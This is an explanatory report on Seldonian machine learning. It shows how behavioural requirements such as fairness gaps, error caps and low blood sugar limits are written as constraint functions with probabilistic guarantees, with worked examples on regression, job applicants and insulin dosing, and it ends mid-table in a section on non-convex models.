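# Objectives and safety constraints in machine learning: stating behavioural requirements as limits on a model's error

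## Background: learning as optimisation, and where limits enter

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity a learning algorithm maximises or minimises, and a constraint is a limit the result must respect. Someone building a system to predict how job applicants will perform might choose accuracy as the objective and add the constraint that predictions must not tend to be too low for women and too high for men. Learning algorithms have long handled objectives well but constraints badly. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed a framework they call Seldonian for handling constraints. The user writes the constraint as an inequality on something measurable, usually an error, and the algorithm returns a model only when the data give enough evidence that the model meets it.

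### Models, losses and error rates

In this report, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. One simple example is the straight line ŷ = θ₁x + θ₂, which turns an input x into a prediction ŷ. Its parameters are the slope θ₁ and the intercept θ₂, and θ stands for the pair. A large neural network may have billions of parameters, but θ still stands for all of them, and each value of θ specifies one particular model. The θ that a learning algorithm returns is called its solution.

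To choose between lines, the algorithm needs a measure of how wrong each one is. This measure is the loss. For predicting numbers the usual choice is the squared difference between prediction and truth, and its average is the mean squared error, or MSE. Here are two lines and three data points:

| x | Truth | Prediction of ŷ = x | Squared error | Prediction of ŷ = 1.5x | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
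| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| MSE | | | 1.67 | | 0.5 |

The second line has the lowest MSE of any straight line on these three points. Squaring makes one miss of 2 count as much as four misses of 1. It also discards the direction of each miss, which matters later.

Other models sort cases into categories, and they can go wrong in two ways. Take a model that labels tumours as malignant or benign. A false positive is a benign tumour labelled malignant, and the false positive rate is the share of benign tumours that get this label. A false negative is a malignant tumour labelled benign, and the false negative rate is the share of malignant tumours the model misses. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 tumours are malignant. A model that misses 5 of them and labels 90 benign tumours malignant has a false negative rate of 5% and a false positive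 rate of 10%, and it is wrong 95 times. A model that labels every tumour benign has a false negative rate of 100%, but it is wrong 100 times, so its overall accuracy is almost the same.

### Error on the sample and error on the population

The three points in the table are a sample, but the user cares about the error on future cases. The population MSE measures this error as the average squared error over everything the data source could produce. It is written E[(ŷ(X, θ) − Y)²], where E means the expected value over random pairs of input X and true value Y. An algorithm has no access to the distribution behind the data, so it can only estimate the population MSE by computing the sample MSE.

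Sample MSE tends to be too low when the algorithm chose the model using the same points. UMass Amherst's *Simple Problem*, a tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, uses artificial data in which the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and each output equals its input plus noise from the same distribution. The best possible line is ŷ = x, and its population MSE is 1, the variance of the noise. But a line fitted to only three of these points has a sample MSE of one third on average, because its two free parameters can fit most of the noise.

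More data narrows the gap but does not close it. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C*, part of the documentation for a software toolkit for these algorithms, runs the same problem with 1,000 points. It requires an MSE between 1.25 and 2.0, which rules out the best line, and the algorithm returns one with an intercept of about 0.169 and a slope of about 0.174. The MSE of that line is about 1.56 on the 400 points used to choose it and about 1.61 on the points held back. Because the data are artificial, the population MSE can also be calculated, and it is roughly 1.71. With an upper limit of 1.65, this line would therefore meet the limit on both samples but exceed it on the population. A requirement on behaviour applies to the population MSE, but the algorithm can only measure MSE on samples.

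### The standard approach

Nearly all of machine learning starts from one mathematical statement, which Thomas and colleagues call the standard approach:

find θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ.

Θ is the feasible set, the solutions the algorithm may consider, such as all straight lines or all neural networks of a certain shape. The function f is the objective, and "arg max" means the θ at which f is largest. When the model predicts numbers, f is the negative of the MSE, so that larger values are better. For a classifier, f is some measure of how often the labels are right. In reinforcement learning, where the model is a policy that chooses a sequence of actions, f is typically the expected total reward from following the policy. In each case the algorithm uses an estimate of f from data.

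A user can put a limit in only two places in this statement. The first is the feasible set Θ, from which the user can leave out unacceptable solutions. This works if somebody knows which solutions those are, but often nobody does. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a robot controlled by a neural network never to harm a human. Each setting of the network's weights makes the robot behave differently, and the user cannot tell by inspection which settings are dangerous. The second place is f, to which the user can add a penalty for bad behaviour. The penalty needs a weight, and choosing that weight well takes an analysis of the data that many users cannot do.

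### What an accurate model can still do wrong

A user who does nothing to prevent discrimination may get a program that discriminates, even though nothing instructs it to. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the *Science* paper, shows this by comparing two solutions, only one of which behaves badly. If the bad behaviour has no effect on the objective f, the two can tie for the highest value and the algorithm may return either. If the bad behaviour happens to go with a higher f, the algorithm will tend to return the bad solution. The objective protects the user only when bad behaviour lowers f, and nothing guarantees that it will.

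Thomas and colleagues give the example of a straight line that predicts the aptitude of job applicants from a score for the quality of their résumé. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with the same spread in both, and the résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise. The line does not use group membership. Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each and fitted the line with the lowest sample MSE to each set. The average error for group A minus the average error for group B was −0.67, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. On average, the predictions were too low for group A and too high for group B.

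With unlimited data, the line with the lowest MSE is ŷ = ⅔x. Its slope is below 1 because the score is noisy, and pulling every prediction towards the overall average, which is 0 here, keeps the squared errors small. People in A have an average score of 1, so their average prediction is ⅔, which is ⅓ too low. People in B have an average score of −1, so their average prediction is −⅔, which is ⅓ too high. The average error in A minus the average error in B is therefore −⅔. A line that removes this difference has a higher MSE, so minimising the MSE conflicts with fairness in this sense, which Thomas and colleagues stress is one of many.

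The usual causes of such a gap are absent here. Neither group is a minority, the recorded aptitudes are correct, and the gap persists with infinite data. Thomas and colleagues are right that a more flexible model would not help, although their reasoning needs a small correction. The best predictor of any shape is the slightly curved x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2), not ⅔x as they claim, because two bell curves with different centres do not add up to a bell curve. The curved predictor still leaves a gap of about 0.65. Fitting a separate line to each group would close the gap, provided that the user has enough data on both groups and knows each new applicant's group, which résumés often omit.

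Real data show the same thing. *AI Safety*, UMass Amherst's plain-language account of the research, describes three standard algorithms that predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. The average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, to the disadvantage of women.

### Designer and user

Thomas and colleagues distinguish the designer of a learning algorithm, typically a machine learning researcher, from its user, who applies it to a problem. The user could be an engineer working on an autonomous vehicle, a scientist analysing measurements, an office worker fitting a line in Excel or a child with a LEGO robot. Under the standard approach, the user must ensure that the algorithm behaves safely. In the applicants example, the user would have had to notice the gap, rule out several plausible causes, and trace it to a property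 of squared error.

UMass Amherst calls that expectation unreasonable, and holds that people should respond to a failure by asking how designers could have built the algorithm so that the user could avoid it. *Seldonian Toolkit*, the 2023 paper on the software by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, describes the same problem but adds software engineers to it. Doctors and hiring managers know what unsafe or unfair means in their field, but the software engineers who build the systems are usually experts in neither that field nor machine learning.

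The Seldonian framework shifts the burden of preventing bad behaviour from the user of an algorithm to its designer. The standard approach starts with a mathematical statement of the algorithm's task, which is to find a good solution, whereas the Seldonian framework starts with the designer's task, which is to find a good algorithm. It admits only algorithms whose chance of returning a badly behaved solution stays below a level that the user sets. The designer therefore has to establish this guarantee in advance, without knowing whose data the algorithm will run on or which definition of bad behaviour the user will choose. Thomas and colleagues concede that this will probably make the designer's work harder. The user only needs to recognise bad behaviour. For example, a medical researcher can see in a blood sugar record that a patient's level fell dangerously low without knowing which insulin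 pump settings would cause that.

The transfer is incomplete, though. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a model that another algorithm has already trained. A user who buys a finished model therefore doesn't benefit from the care that went into designing a different algorithm.

### Where the framework comes from

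The idea of tolerating a constraint violation as long as its probability stays small comes from operations research. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, introduced a method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) described the approach as permitting violations "up to specified probability limits".

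A chance constraint in this tradition limits the probability that a given plan fails once the uncertain part of the world is revealed. To check it, the planner normally has to know the distribution of the uncertain quantities, but in machine learning that distribution is unknown. Later variants relax this requirement, but Thomas and colleagues found none that could handle their applicants example. Their Seldonian guarantee instead concerns the probability that the algorithm returns a line that treats group A too harshly. Whether a particular line does so is a fixed fact, even if nobody knows it, but the line the algorithm returns depends on the data it receives.

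The framework grew more directly out of work on digital marketing. Thomas and other collaborators had built reinforcement learning algorithms that chose which advertisement to show a visitor and guaranteed that a new policy would, with high probability, perform no worse than a baseline the user set. Those algorithms allowed only that constraint. The general framework was submitted to *Science* in November 2016 and appeared as a preprint in 2017 with examples from regression and reinforcement learning. The journal published it in November 2019, with two more authors and added classification experiments. Researchers have since applied it to language models, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025).

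The name is a homage to Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. Asimov's robots are built to obey three laws, the first of which forbids harming a human. In Thomas and colleagues' view, the laws fail to control the robots adequately because they do not account for probability, whereas Seldon solved a machine learning problem that would likely have needed probabilistic constraints.

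### What the framework leaves to its users

The framework in Thomas and colleagues' *Science* paper is for users who know what behaviour to avoid but have had no effective way to specify it. They say at the start that it does not give machines a notion of morality or human-like values, and that it does not prevent bad behaviour the user never thought of.

Even in that case, people still have to do much of the work. In the diabetes example from Thomas and colleagues, an algorithm adjusts insulin doses under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent. They leave the practitioner to decide questions such as whether a severe episode should count for more than a mild one, and whether a slight rise in mild episodes would be acceptable in return for far less time with high blood sugar. The second limit is harder to address because the user gets no warning of it. An employer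 who constrains the gap between men and women has not limited the gap between older and younger applicants, and the algorithm will still return a solution.

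## Writing a requirement as a function that must not exceed zero

People usually state a requirement as a sentence, such as "the predictions should not favour men". A Seldonian algorithm needs it as a constraint function, g, which takes a solution θ and returns one number. The solution meets the requirement if g(θ) is zero or less, and breaks it otherwise.

### From a sentence to an inequality

Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their entrance exams, and someone there complains that the predictions are too low for women and too high for men. The complaint is about the model's errors, since predicting higher grades for women is correct if women earn higher grades. The university therefore measures the signed error ŷ − Y, which is negative when a prediction is too low and positive when it is too high. Any model makes some errors in both directions, so the university compares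 the average error for women with the average error for men.

The university must then decide whose errors to average. The Seldonian framework normally uses population averages, which assumes that next year's applicants will resemble past ones. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee could be made to hold when the two groups differ slightly.

What remains is the threshold ε, the largest gap the university will accept. Thomas and colleagues used 0.05 grade points in their experiment with students from Brazil. The requirement becomes

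|E[ŷ − Y | woman] − E[ŷ − Y | man]| ≤ 0.05,

and moving everything to the left-hand side gives the constraint function

g(θ) = |E[ŷ − Y | woman] − E[ŷ − Y | man]| − 0.05.

Ordinary linear regression had a gap of about 0.28 on these data, so its g is about 0.23 and it fails. A model with a gap of 0.03 would have a g of −0.02 and pass. When the requirement is a minimum instead of a maximum, the subtraction is reversed, so "accuracy of at least 0.9" becomes g = 0.9 − accuracy.

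Choosing which quantity to limit is harder than the algebra. The university could have compared average predictions instead of average errors, as some definitions of fairness do, but the two requirements can be incompatible. In the example with job applicants, group A's average aptitude is 2 higher than group B's, so the gap in average errors always equals the gap in average predictions minus 2, and no model can bring both gaps close to zero. Thomas and colleagues point out that a Seldonian algorithm given both constraints should, with high probability, answer "No Solution Found", its reply when it cannot certify any model. The user then learns that something is wrong with the request, but not what.

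### An error between 1.25 and 2.0

The practice problem from UMass Amherst's tutorial is simple enough to work out exactly which solutions the constraints allow. The objective is to minimise the MSE of a straight line, and the MSE must be at most 2.0 and at least 1.25. As constraint functions:

- g₁(θ) = MSE(θ) − 2.0
- g₂(θ) = 1.25 − MSE(θ)

In this problem Y = X + N, where the input X and the noise N are independent and both standard normal. The error of the line ŷ = θ₁X + θ₂ is therefore

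ŷ − Y = (θ₁ − 1)X + θ₂ − N.

Squaring this gives three squared terms and three cross terms. The cross terms average zero, because X and N are independent and each has an average of zero. The averages of X² and N² are both 1, which leaves

MSE(θ) = 1 + (θ₁ − 1)² + θ₂².

The 1 in the MSE is noise that no line can remove. If we plot each line as a point, with its slope θ₁ on one axis and its intercept θ₂ on the other, the remaining terms, (θ₁ − 1)² + θ₂², are the squared distance from the best line, which has slope 1 and intercept 0. An MSE of at most 2.0 means a distance of at most 1, and an MSE of at least 1.25 means a distance of at least 0.5. The permitted lines therefore form a ring around the best line, which itself violates the second constraint.

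| Slope | Intercept | MSE | g₁ | g₂ | Permitted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.174 | 0.169 | 1.71 | −0.29 | −0.46 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | −0.75 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | −1.00 | No |

The lowest permitted MSE is 1.25, and every line on the inner edge of the ring has it, so infinitely many solutions tie for best. The fourth row is the line that Seldonian ML's software returned, which lies well inside the ring. The fifth row is a line that always predicts 0, which the constraints also allow.

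In practice nobody would want to keep a model's error above a minimum. Seldonian ML calls the lower limit contrived, and says it stands in for the common case where a safety or fairness constraint conflicts with the objective. Without the lower limit, the example would test very little, because the line with the lowest MSE would also satisfy the upper limit. The objective favours lines near the centre of the ring, but g₂ rules the centre out. UMass Amherst wanted to see whether an algorithm could handle that conflict.

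Each constraint has an allowed failure probability, δ, of 0.1. The algorithm must keep the chance of returning a line with an MSE above 2.0 to at most 0.1, and do the same for an MSE below 1.25. The chance of either failure is then at most 0.2, so both constraints hold with a probability of at least 0.8. A user who wants both to hold with a probability of at least 0.9 can replace them with the single function g = max(g₁, g₂), which is above zero whenever g₁ or g₂ is, and give it a δ of 0.1.

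### Four common forms

Many requirements fit one of four patterns. In the formulas below, p_A and p_B are the shares of groups A and B that receive a positive prediction, FNR is the false negative rate, and b is the probability of a bad outcome.

| Form | Example of a requirement | g(θ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between groups | The two shares differ by at most 0.15 | abs(p_A − p_B) − 0.15 |
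| Ratio between groups | The lower share is at least 80% of the higher | 0.8 − min(p_A/p_B, p_B/p_A) |
| Cap on a rate | The model misses at most 0.1% of malignant tumours | FNR(θ) − 0.001 |
| No worse than the present system | Bad outcomes become no more likely | b(θ) − b(θ_present) |

The ratio form goes back to the 80% rule, which a California advisory committee developed in 1971. Under this rule, an employer who hires 50% of male applicants must hire at least 40% of female applicants. The Seldonian Toolkit's example code sets a stricter minimum ratio of 0.9, with a δ of 0.05.

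A limit on the difference between two groups' rates and a limit on their ratio can give opposite results. If a bank approves 3% of applicants in one group and 1% in the other, the difference of 0.02 is far below the limit of 0.15, but the ratio of one third fails the 80% rule. If it approves 95% and 78%, the difference of 0.17 is too large, but the ratio of 0.82 passes. Neither form limits the overall level. A model that misses 40% of malignant tumours in both groups meets both limits, so a user who cares about the level also needs to cap the miss rate itself.

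To set a cap, the user needs some idea of what is achievable. Requiring the new system to do no worse than the present one avoids this need, which is why Thomas and colleagues chose that form for insulin dosing, where no treatment can rule out low blood sugar entirely. The drawback is that a bad present system makes the constraint weak. In one experiment, they ran the algorithm on ten simulated adults from the same initial range of dose settings, which suited some of them poorly. For those patients, the constraint only required that low blood sugar be no more prevalent than under the poor settings.

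Published definitions of fairness often require exact equality between groups, which no finite amount of data could confirm. Thomas and colleagues turned these definitions into constraint functions by adding a tolerance, such as 0.2 for the gap in false negative rates and 0.15 for the gap in the share of positive predictions.

### Three ways for a user to supply g

Because g is defined on the population, the user has to give the algorithm a way to estimate or bound g from data. Seldonian algorithms let the user do this in three ways.

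**Unbiased estimates.** The user writes a formula that turns each data point into a rough estimate of g that is right on average. For g₁ in the practice problem, the formula is (ŷ − Y)² − 2.0. Applied to the line ŷ = x and the points (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 5), it gives −1, −2 and 2, which average −0.33. Only the average counts, so the positive value for the third point doesn't mean that the line breaks the constraint.

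To estimate the gap in error between two groups, Thomas and colleagues pair people across the groups and subtract one error from the other in each pair, so the size of the smaller group limits the number of estimates. These estimates are right on average for the gap, but their absolute values are not right on average for its size. They therefore split the limit on the gap's absolute value into two constraints, that the gap be at most ε and at least −ε, and allow each a failure probability of δ/2.

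**Labels on bad outcomes.** UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, another of the tutorials, describes an interface for users who can recognise a bad outcome but would struggle to write a formula for it. The user labels each outcome 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is not. For each case, the algorithm subtracts the present system's label from the new solution's label. The average difference estimates the change in the probability of a bad outcome, so this interface produces the "no worse than the present system" form. If the user replaces the present system's label with a fixed number such as 0.02, the requirement caps the rate of bad outcomes at that number.

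Labelling is easiest in reinforcement learning, where the user only has to judge what actually happened, such as a day's blood sugar record. With a classifier, the user may have to judge every possible prediction for every data point, because the classifier might have given other answers. A regression model can predict infinitely many values, so the user has to write a rule that assigns the labels.

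Some quantities, such as the ratio between groups, have no unbiased estimate. Stephen Giguere solved this by letting the user build g from simpler quantities that do have one, called base variables, such as the MSE for men or the false positive rate for women. An example from UMass Amherst is the typed expression `abs(False_Positive_Male - False_Positive_Female) - 0.01`. The software computes a confidence interval for each base variable, which is a range that contains the true value with high probability, and uses these intervals to work out a range for the whole expression.

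For example, the constraint might be |MSE_Male − MSE_Female| − 1, and the data might give an MSE range of 2.1 to 2.6 for men and 1.8 to 2.3 for women.

1. Subtraction: the difference is smallest when the men's MSE is at its lowest and the women's at its highest, which gives 2.1 − 2.3 = −0.2. It is largest in the opposite case, 2.6 − 1.8 = 0.8. The range is −0.2 to 0.8.
2. Absolute value: the size of the difference lies between 0 and 0.8.
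3. Subtracting 1: g lies between −1 and −0.2.

The upper end is below zero, so the solution passes. Now suppose there are fewer data, and the ranges widen to 1.9 to 2.8 for men and 1.6 to 2.5 for women. The midpoints are the same as before, with a gap of 0.3, but the difference could now be as large as 1.2. The upper end for g is 0.2 and the solution fails. All the base ranges have to be correct at the same time with a probability of at least 1 − δ. (UMass Amherst's tutorial has "probability δ" at this point, which is evidently a slip.)

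This method is convenient but cautious, because it assumes that the men's MSE is at the top of its range while the women's is at the bottom. When the estimates for the two groups are independent, a direct interval for the difference is narrower. With the original numbers and the usual normal approximation, its upper end would be about 0.65 instead of 0.8. A user who types an expression may therefore need more data than one who supplies estimates of the same gap directly.

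*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents RobinHood, an algorithm that lets users construct their own definitions of fairness in this way. RobinHood learns from past records to choose one action per case, and the researchers tested it on a tutoring system, among other applications. The Seldonian Toolkit has since added a graphical interface in which users drag blocks into place to build constraints and enter a δ for each (*Seldonian Interface GUI documentation*).

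This freedom requires more computation. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) criticises RobinHood for relying on black-box optimisation, which tries out solutions without using the structure of the problem and so, the paper says, is hard to apply to large data sets with many variables. In NeurIPS's published reviews (2019), one of RobinHood's reviewers argued that the paper relied too heavily on the word "fair", when its actual contribution was to make models satisfy statistical properties. That criticism seems right, and it applies to all three interfaces, because the guarantee covers only the expression the user typed, which may not capture fairness.

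### The rate inside g and the probability outside it

A behavioural constraint often contains two probabilities that are easy to mix up. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that labels tumours as benign or malignant. The user wants it to miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours, so g(θ) = FNR(θ) − 0.001. The user also sets δ, say to 0.05.

The 0.1% limits the share of malignant tumours that a particular network misses, and the 5% limits the probability, over possible training sets, that the algorithm returns a network exceeding that share. If 1,000 hospitals each collected their own data from the same population and ran the algorithm, at most about 50 of them should get a network that misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumours. Some may get no network, and the rest would get one that meets the limit.

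Swapping the numbers produces a very different requirement. With a limit of 5% and a δ of 0.001, only about one hospital in 1,000 would get a network over the limit, but the rest could get networks that miss up to one malignant tumour in 20. Lowering δ makes a network less likely to exceed the limit but doesn't change the limit itself.

δ also does not limit how badly a network can fail. A network that breaks the constraint might miss 0.2% of malignant tumours or all of them. If every hospital gets a network, the 0.1% limit and δ = 0.05 guarantee only that the chance of missing a random patient's malignant tumour is at most 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%. The real figure would normally be much lower, because a network is more likely to fail narrowly than to miss every tumour.

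Thomas and colleagues' supplement contains an error in this example. It defines the constraint in terms of false negatives, but a later sentence has "false positives". A limit on false positives would not protect patients whose cancer the network misses.

### Averages, subgroups and tails

All the constraint functions so far limit an average or a rate, which can be acceptable even when the predictions are very wrong for some people. Suppose a model's predictions are off by 10 for 1% of people, and its MSE is 1 for everyone else. The overall MSE is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, which meets a limit of 2.0. Averages of signed errors hide even more, because positive and negative errors cancel. If the predictions are half a grade too low for older women and half a grade too high for younger women, and the two groups are equally large, the average error for women is zero.

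A user who knows which groups matter can write a separate constraint for each:

g_k(θ) = E[loss | group k] − ε.

This needs enough data on every group. Thomas and colleagues' strictest algorithms use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a safety margin of b√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to an average over m cases, where b is the range of values a case can take. For an error rate, b is 1, and a margin of 0.05 with a δ of 0.05 requires about 600 cases. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample needs about 60,000 people to include 600 of its members.

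The amount of data needed rises quickly as the groups multiply. Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups and ten regions make 400 combinations. If the 43,303 students in Thomas and colleagues' data were spread evenly, each combination would have about 108. If all 400 constraints must hold together with a probability of 0.95, the margin is about 0.2. No subgroup could then be certified as meeting a 10% limit on the error rate, even one with no observed errors. Most of the increase comes from dividing the data among the combinations, since dividing δ by 400 only triples the number of cases each group needs for a given margin.

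Another option is to limit the loss of whichever group fares worst:

g(θ) = max over groups k of E[loss | group k], minus ε.

Thomas and colleagues call the first part of this function "representation disparity". The maximum is below ε exactly when every group is below ε, so the same solutions pass as with separate constraints, and this form needs about as much data. One δ now covers all the groups, however. A model also cannot satisfy this form by treating the better-off group worse, which is an advantage over limiting the difference between groups. But it protects only groups that the user has named and that are recorded in the data.

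A limit on tail risk does not need named groups. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss among the worst cases, for instance the worst 1%:

g(θ) = CVaR₁%(loss) − ε.

For the model that was off by 10 for 1% of people, the CVaR of the squared error is 100, which makes plain the large errors that are hard to see in the MSE. Limiting the CVaR also limits the average loss of every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of the population, including subgroups nobody thought of, because no such group can have a higher average loss than the worst 1% of cases.

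This protects subgroups only loosely, however, because the worst cases include people whose errors are large by chance. In the practice problem, even the best line has a CVaR of about 8.4, all of it from noise, although its MSE is 1. For any line to meet the constraint, ε would have to be at least that high, and a subgroup of 1% could then have an MSE of 8 without breaking it. Tail limits also use data inefficiently, because only ten out of 1,000 cases belong to the worst 1%. Thomas and colleagues mention that other methods build CVaR into the objective, typically without practical guarantees. UMass Amherst lists confidence intervals for CVaR among the open problems whose solution might make new kinds of constraint possible.

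A measure that accounts for severity can require less data than one that does not. Thomas and colleagues compared two measures of low blood sugar for insulin dosing. One was the share of the day a patient spent at or below 70 mg/dL, which treats a reading of 69 the same as a reading of 40. The other gave more weight to lower readings. The algorithm needed more data with the first measure, probably because that measure was zero more often, which made each day's record less informative.

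In the same experiments, Thomas and colleagues averaged over one patient's days instead of over many patients, so that a benefit to others could not offset harm to that patient. Good days can still offset bad ones, and all the data have to come from that one patient.

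## What belongs in the objective and what belongs in the constraints

A user who can write a requirement as g(θ) ≤ 0 still has to decide whether to make it a constraint. The user could instead put g(θ) in the objective, for the algorithm to reduce where it can. The two choices can produce very different models from the same data.

### Requirements and preferences

An algorithm uses the objective to rank the lines that meet the constraints, so any improvement in the objective counts. If the objective is to minimize MSE, a line with an MSE of 0.90 ranks above one with 0.91, and a line with 0.89 ranks above both. A line either meets a constraint or breaks it. If the limit on the gap between two groups is 0.1, a line with a gap of 0.11 is rejected however accurate it is, and a line with a gap of 0.02 satisfies the constraint no better than one with a gap of 0.09.

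When a constraint conflicts with the objective, the best permitted model is usually right at the limit, because staying further inside it would reduce accuracy. A limit of 0.1 therefore tends to produce a gap of about 0.1, minus any margin the algorithm leaves for uncertainty in the data. A user who wants a smaller gap has to lower the limit or also include the gap in the objective.

The UMass tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* shows how an algorithm can keep the objective separate from the constraints. The algorithm maximizes the objective only among solutions that it predicts will pass a later safety test. If it considered only the objective, it would often choose a solution that fails the test, and the user would get no solution.

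Thomas and colleagues decide which requirements should be constraints by asking whether one is "strictly of more importance" than the rest. If one is, and nobody can meet it with certainty, it suits their framework. If none is, they recommend multi-objective methods, which look for good compromises between several goals.

Thomas and colleagues use the example of insulin dosing, where three things matter: how often blood sugar falls too low, how far it strays from the ideal level, and how much insulin the person injects overall. Low blood sugar can sharply raise the risk of dying within five years, so they constrain it to be no worse than under the present system. High insulin levels also do harm over the years, but much less, so they put total insulin into the objective along with control of blood sugar and let the algorithm trade one against the other. A penalty for low blood sugar would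 not have been enough, since the standard algorithm in their experiment had one and still often made low blood sugar more common.

Thomas and colleagues rule out accepting more low blood sugar in exchange for other benefits once it passes a certain level. Taken literally, "strictly more important" would require the algorithm to make low blood sugar as rare as possible regardless of other effects, and the surest way to do that is to give no insulin. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) also base their test on a threshold in *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints in deep learning. They reserve constraints for quantities that must stay on one side of a meaningful threshold, and consider a penalty more natural for soft preferences and for rough proxies with no clear threshold.

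### The job applicants, worked exactly

The example with job applicants is simple enough to calculate what a constraint costs. Aptitude Y averages 1 in group A and −1 in the equally large group B, with a variance of 1 in each, and the résumé score is X = Y + N, where N is standard normal noise. The error of the line ŷ = θ₁X + θ₂ is

ŷ − Y = (θ₁ − 1)Y + θ₁N + θ₂.

Its average is (θ₁ − 1) + θ₂ in group A and −(θ₁ − 1) + θ₂ in group B. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

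gap = 2(θ₁ − 1).

The intercept cancels out, so moving the line up or down cannot change the gap. Over all applicants, Y averages 0 and Y² averages 2, which gives

MSE = 2(1 − θ₁)² + θ₁² + θ₂².

The best intercept is therefore 0. The slope with the lowest MSE is again 2/3, which gives the same gap of −0.67 and an MSE of 0.667.

Now suppose the employer limits the size of the gap to ε. Any ε below 0.67 rules out the best line, and the best remaining line lies exactly at the limit, with a slope of 1 − ε/2. Substituting this slope into the MSE gives

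MSE = 1 − ε + 0.75ε².

This is the trade-off curve: the lowest MSE available at each limit.

| Limit ε | Slope of best line | MSE | Lagrange multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.688 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.768 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.908 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Lagrange multiplier in the last column is the rate at which the MSE rises as the limit ε falls, here 1 − 1.5ε. At ε = 0.1 the exact MSE is 0.9075 and the multiplier is 0.85, so lowering the limit by 0.01 should raise the MSE by roughly 0.0085. The actual rise is 0.0086.

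The MSE rises faster as the limit gets stricter. Cutting the gap from 0.67 to 0.5 adds 0.02 to the MSE, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0 adds 0.09. At a limit of 0.1, the employer accepts an MSE 36% higher than the best line's.

### Setting ε and setting λ

The employer could instead add a penalty to the objective and ask for the line with the lowest value of

MSE + λ × (size of the gap).

The algorithm will then reduce the gap until any further reduction would raise the rest of the objective by more than λ per unit. For λ below 1, this leaves a gap of (2/3)(1 − λ). A weight of 0.85 gives a gap of 0.1, which is the limit set by the constraint. Thomas and colleagues report from simulations that the weight has to be about 4.9. This calculation does not reproduce that result, since a weight of 1 is enough to remove the gap.

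Thomas and colleagues point out in the preprint that a wrong guess for λ can have serious consequences. In the exact calculation, an employer who sets λ to half the right value gets a gap of 0.38, almost four times the intended limit. Setting λ to twice the right value removes the gap but raises the MSE to 1, so the employer gets more fairness than it asked for and less accuracy.

They argue that users will find ε easier to set than λ because ε is in units users already understand. A limit of 0.1 means that the two groups' average errors may differ by at most a tenth of an aptitude point, and an employer can judge whether that is acceptable before seeing any data. A weight of 0.85 means accepting up to 0.85 more MSE for each point by which the gap shrinks, and the resulting gap depends on a trade-off curve that nobody has seen yet.

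For example, suppose the noise in the résumé scores has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The weight that gives a gap of 0.1 rises from 0.85 to 3.7. An employer who kept the weight at 0.85 would get a gap of 1.05 instead of 0.1. The required weight also depends on how the employer writes the penalty. In the original example, penalising the square of the gap would require a weight of 4.25.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but ε also has a drawback. It limits the behaviour however much the MSE has to rise, whereas λ sets the trade-off between the two and lets the behaviour vary. With the noisier scores, a limit of 0.1 raises the MSE to about 3.6. Predicting an aptitude of 0 for everyone would give an MSE of only 2, though with a gap of 2. An employer who set the limit without checking the MSE might not notice that the predictions had become nearly useless.

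Multi-objective methods let the user see the trade-off before choosing. Many of them compute the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. For the job applicants, with MSE and the size of the gap as the two objectives, the frontier is the set of lines with slopes from 2/3 to 1. Thomas and colleagues object that the user must still pick one of these lines, which amounts to choosing λ. But a user who can see the whole frontier could just as well pick a line by the size of its gap. The more serious problem is that the algorithm has to estimate the frontier from data, so the line the user picks may have a larger gap than estimated.

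### Models that no penalty weight can select

For the job applicants, a penalty can replace the constraint. Every limit ε between 0 and 0.67 has a penalty weight λ that gives the same line, such as λ = 0.85 for ε = 0.1.

The reason is that the problem is convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. When the loss and the constraint function are both convex, the trade-off curve is convex too. Minimising loss + λ × harm is equivalent to sliding a straight line with slope −λ up from below until it touches the curve. On a convex curve, a line of the right slope can touch at any point. Ramirez and colleagues prove that a matching weight exists under these conditions if the constrained solution has a Lagrange multiplier. They add that users have to know this multiplier to use it as the weight, and they rarely do.

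Large neural networks are not convex in their parameters, and there the objection can fail. Three models are enough to show it:

| Model | Loss | Harm | Loss + λ × harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
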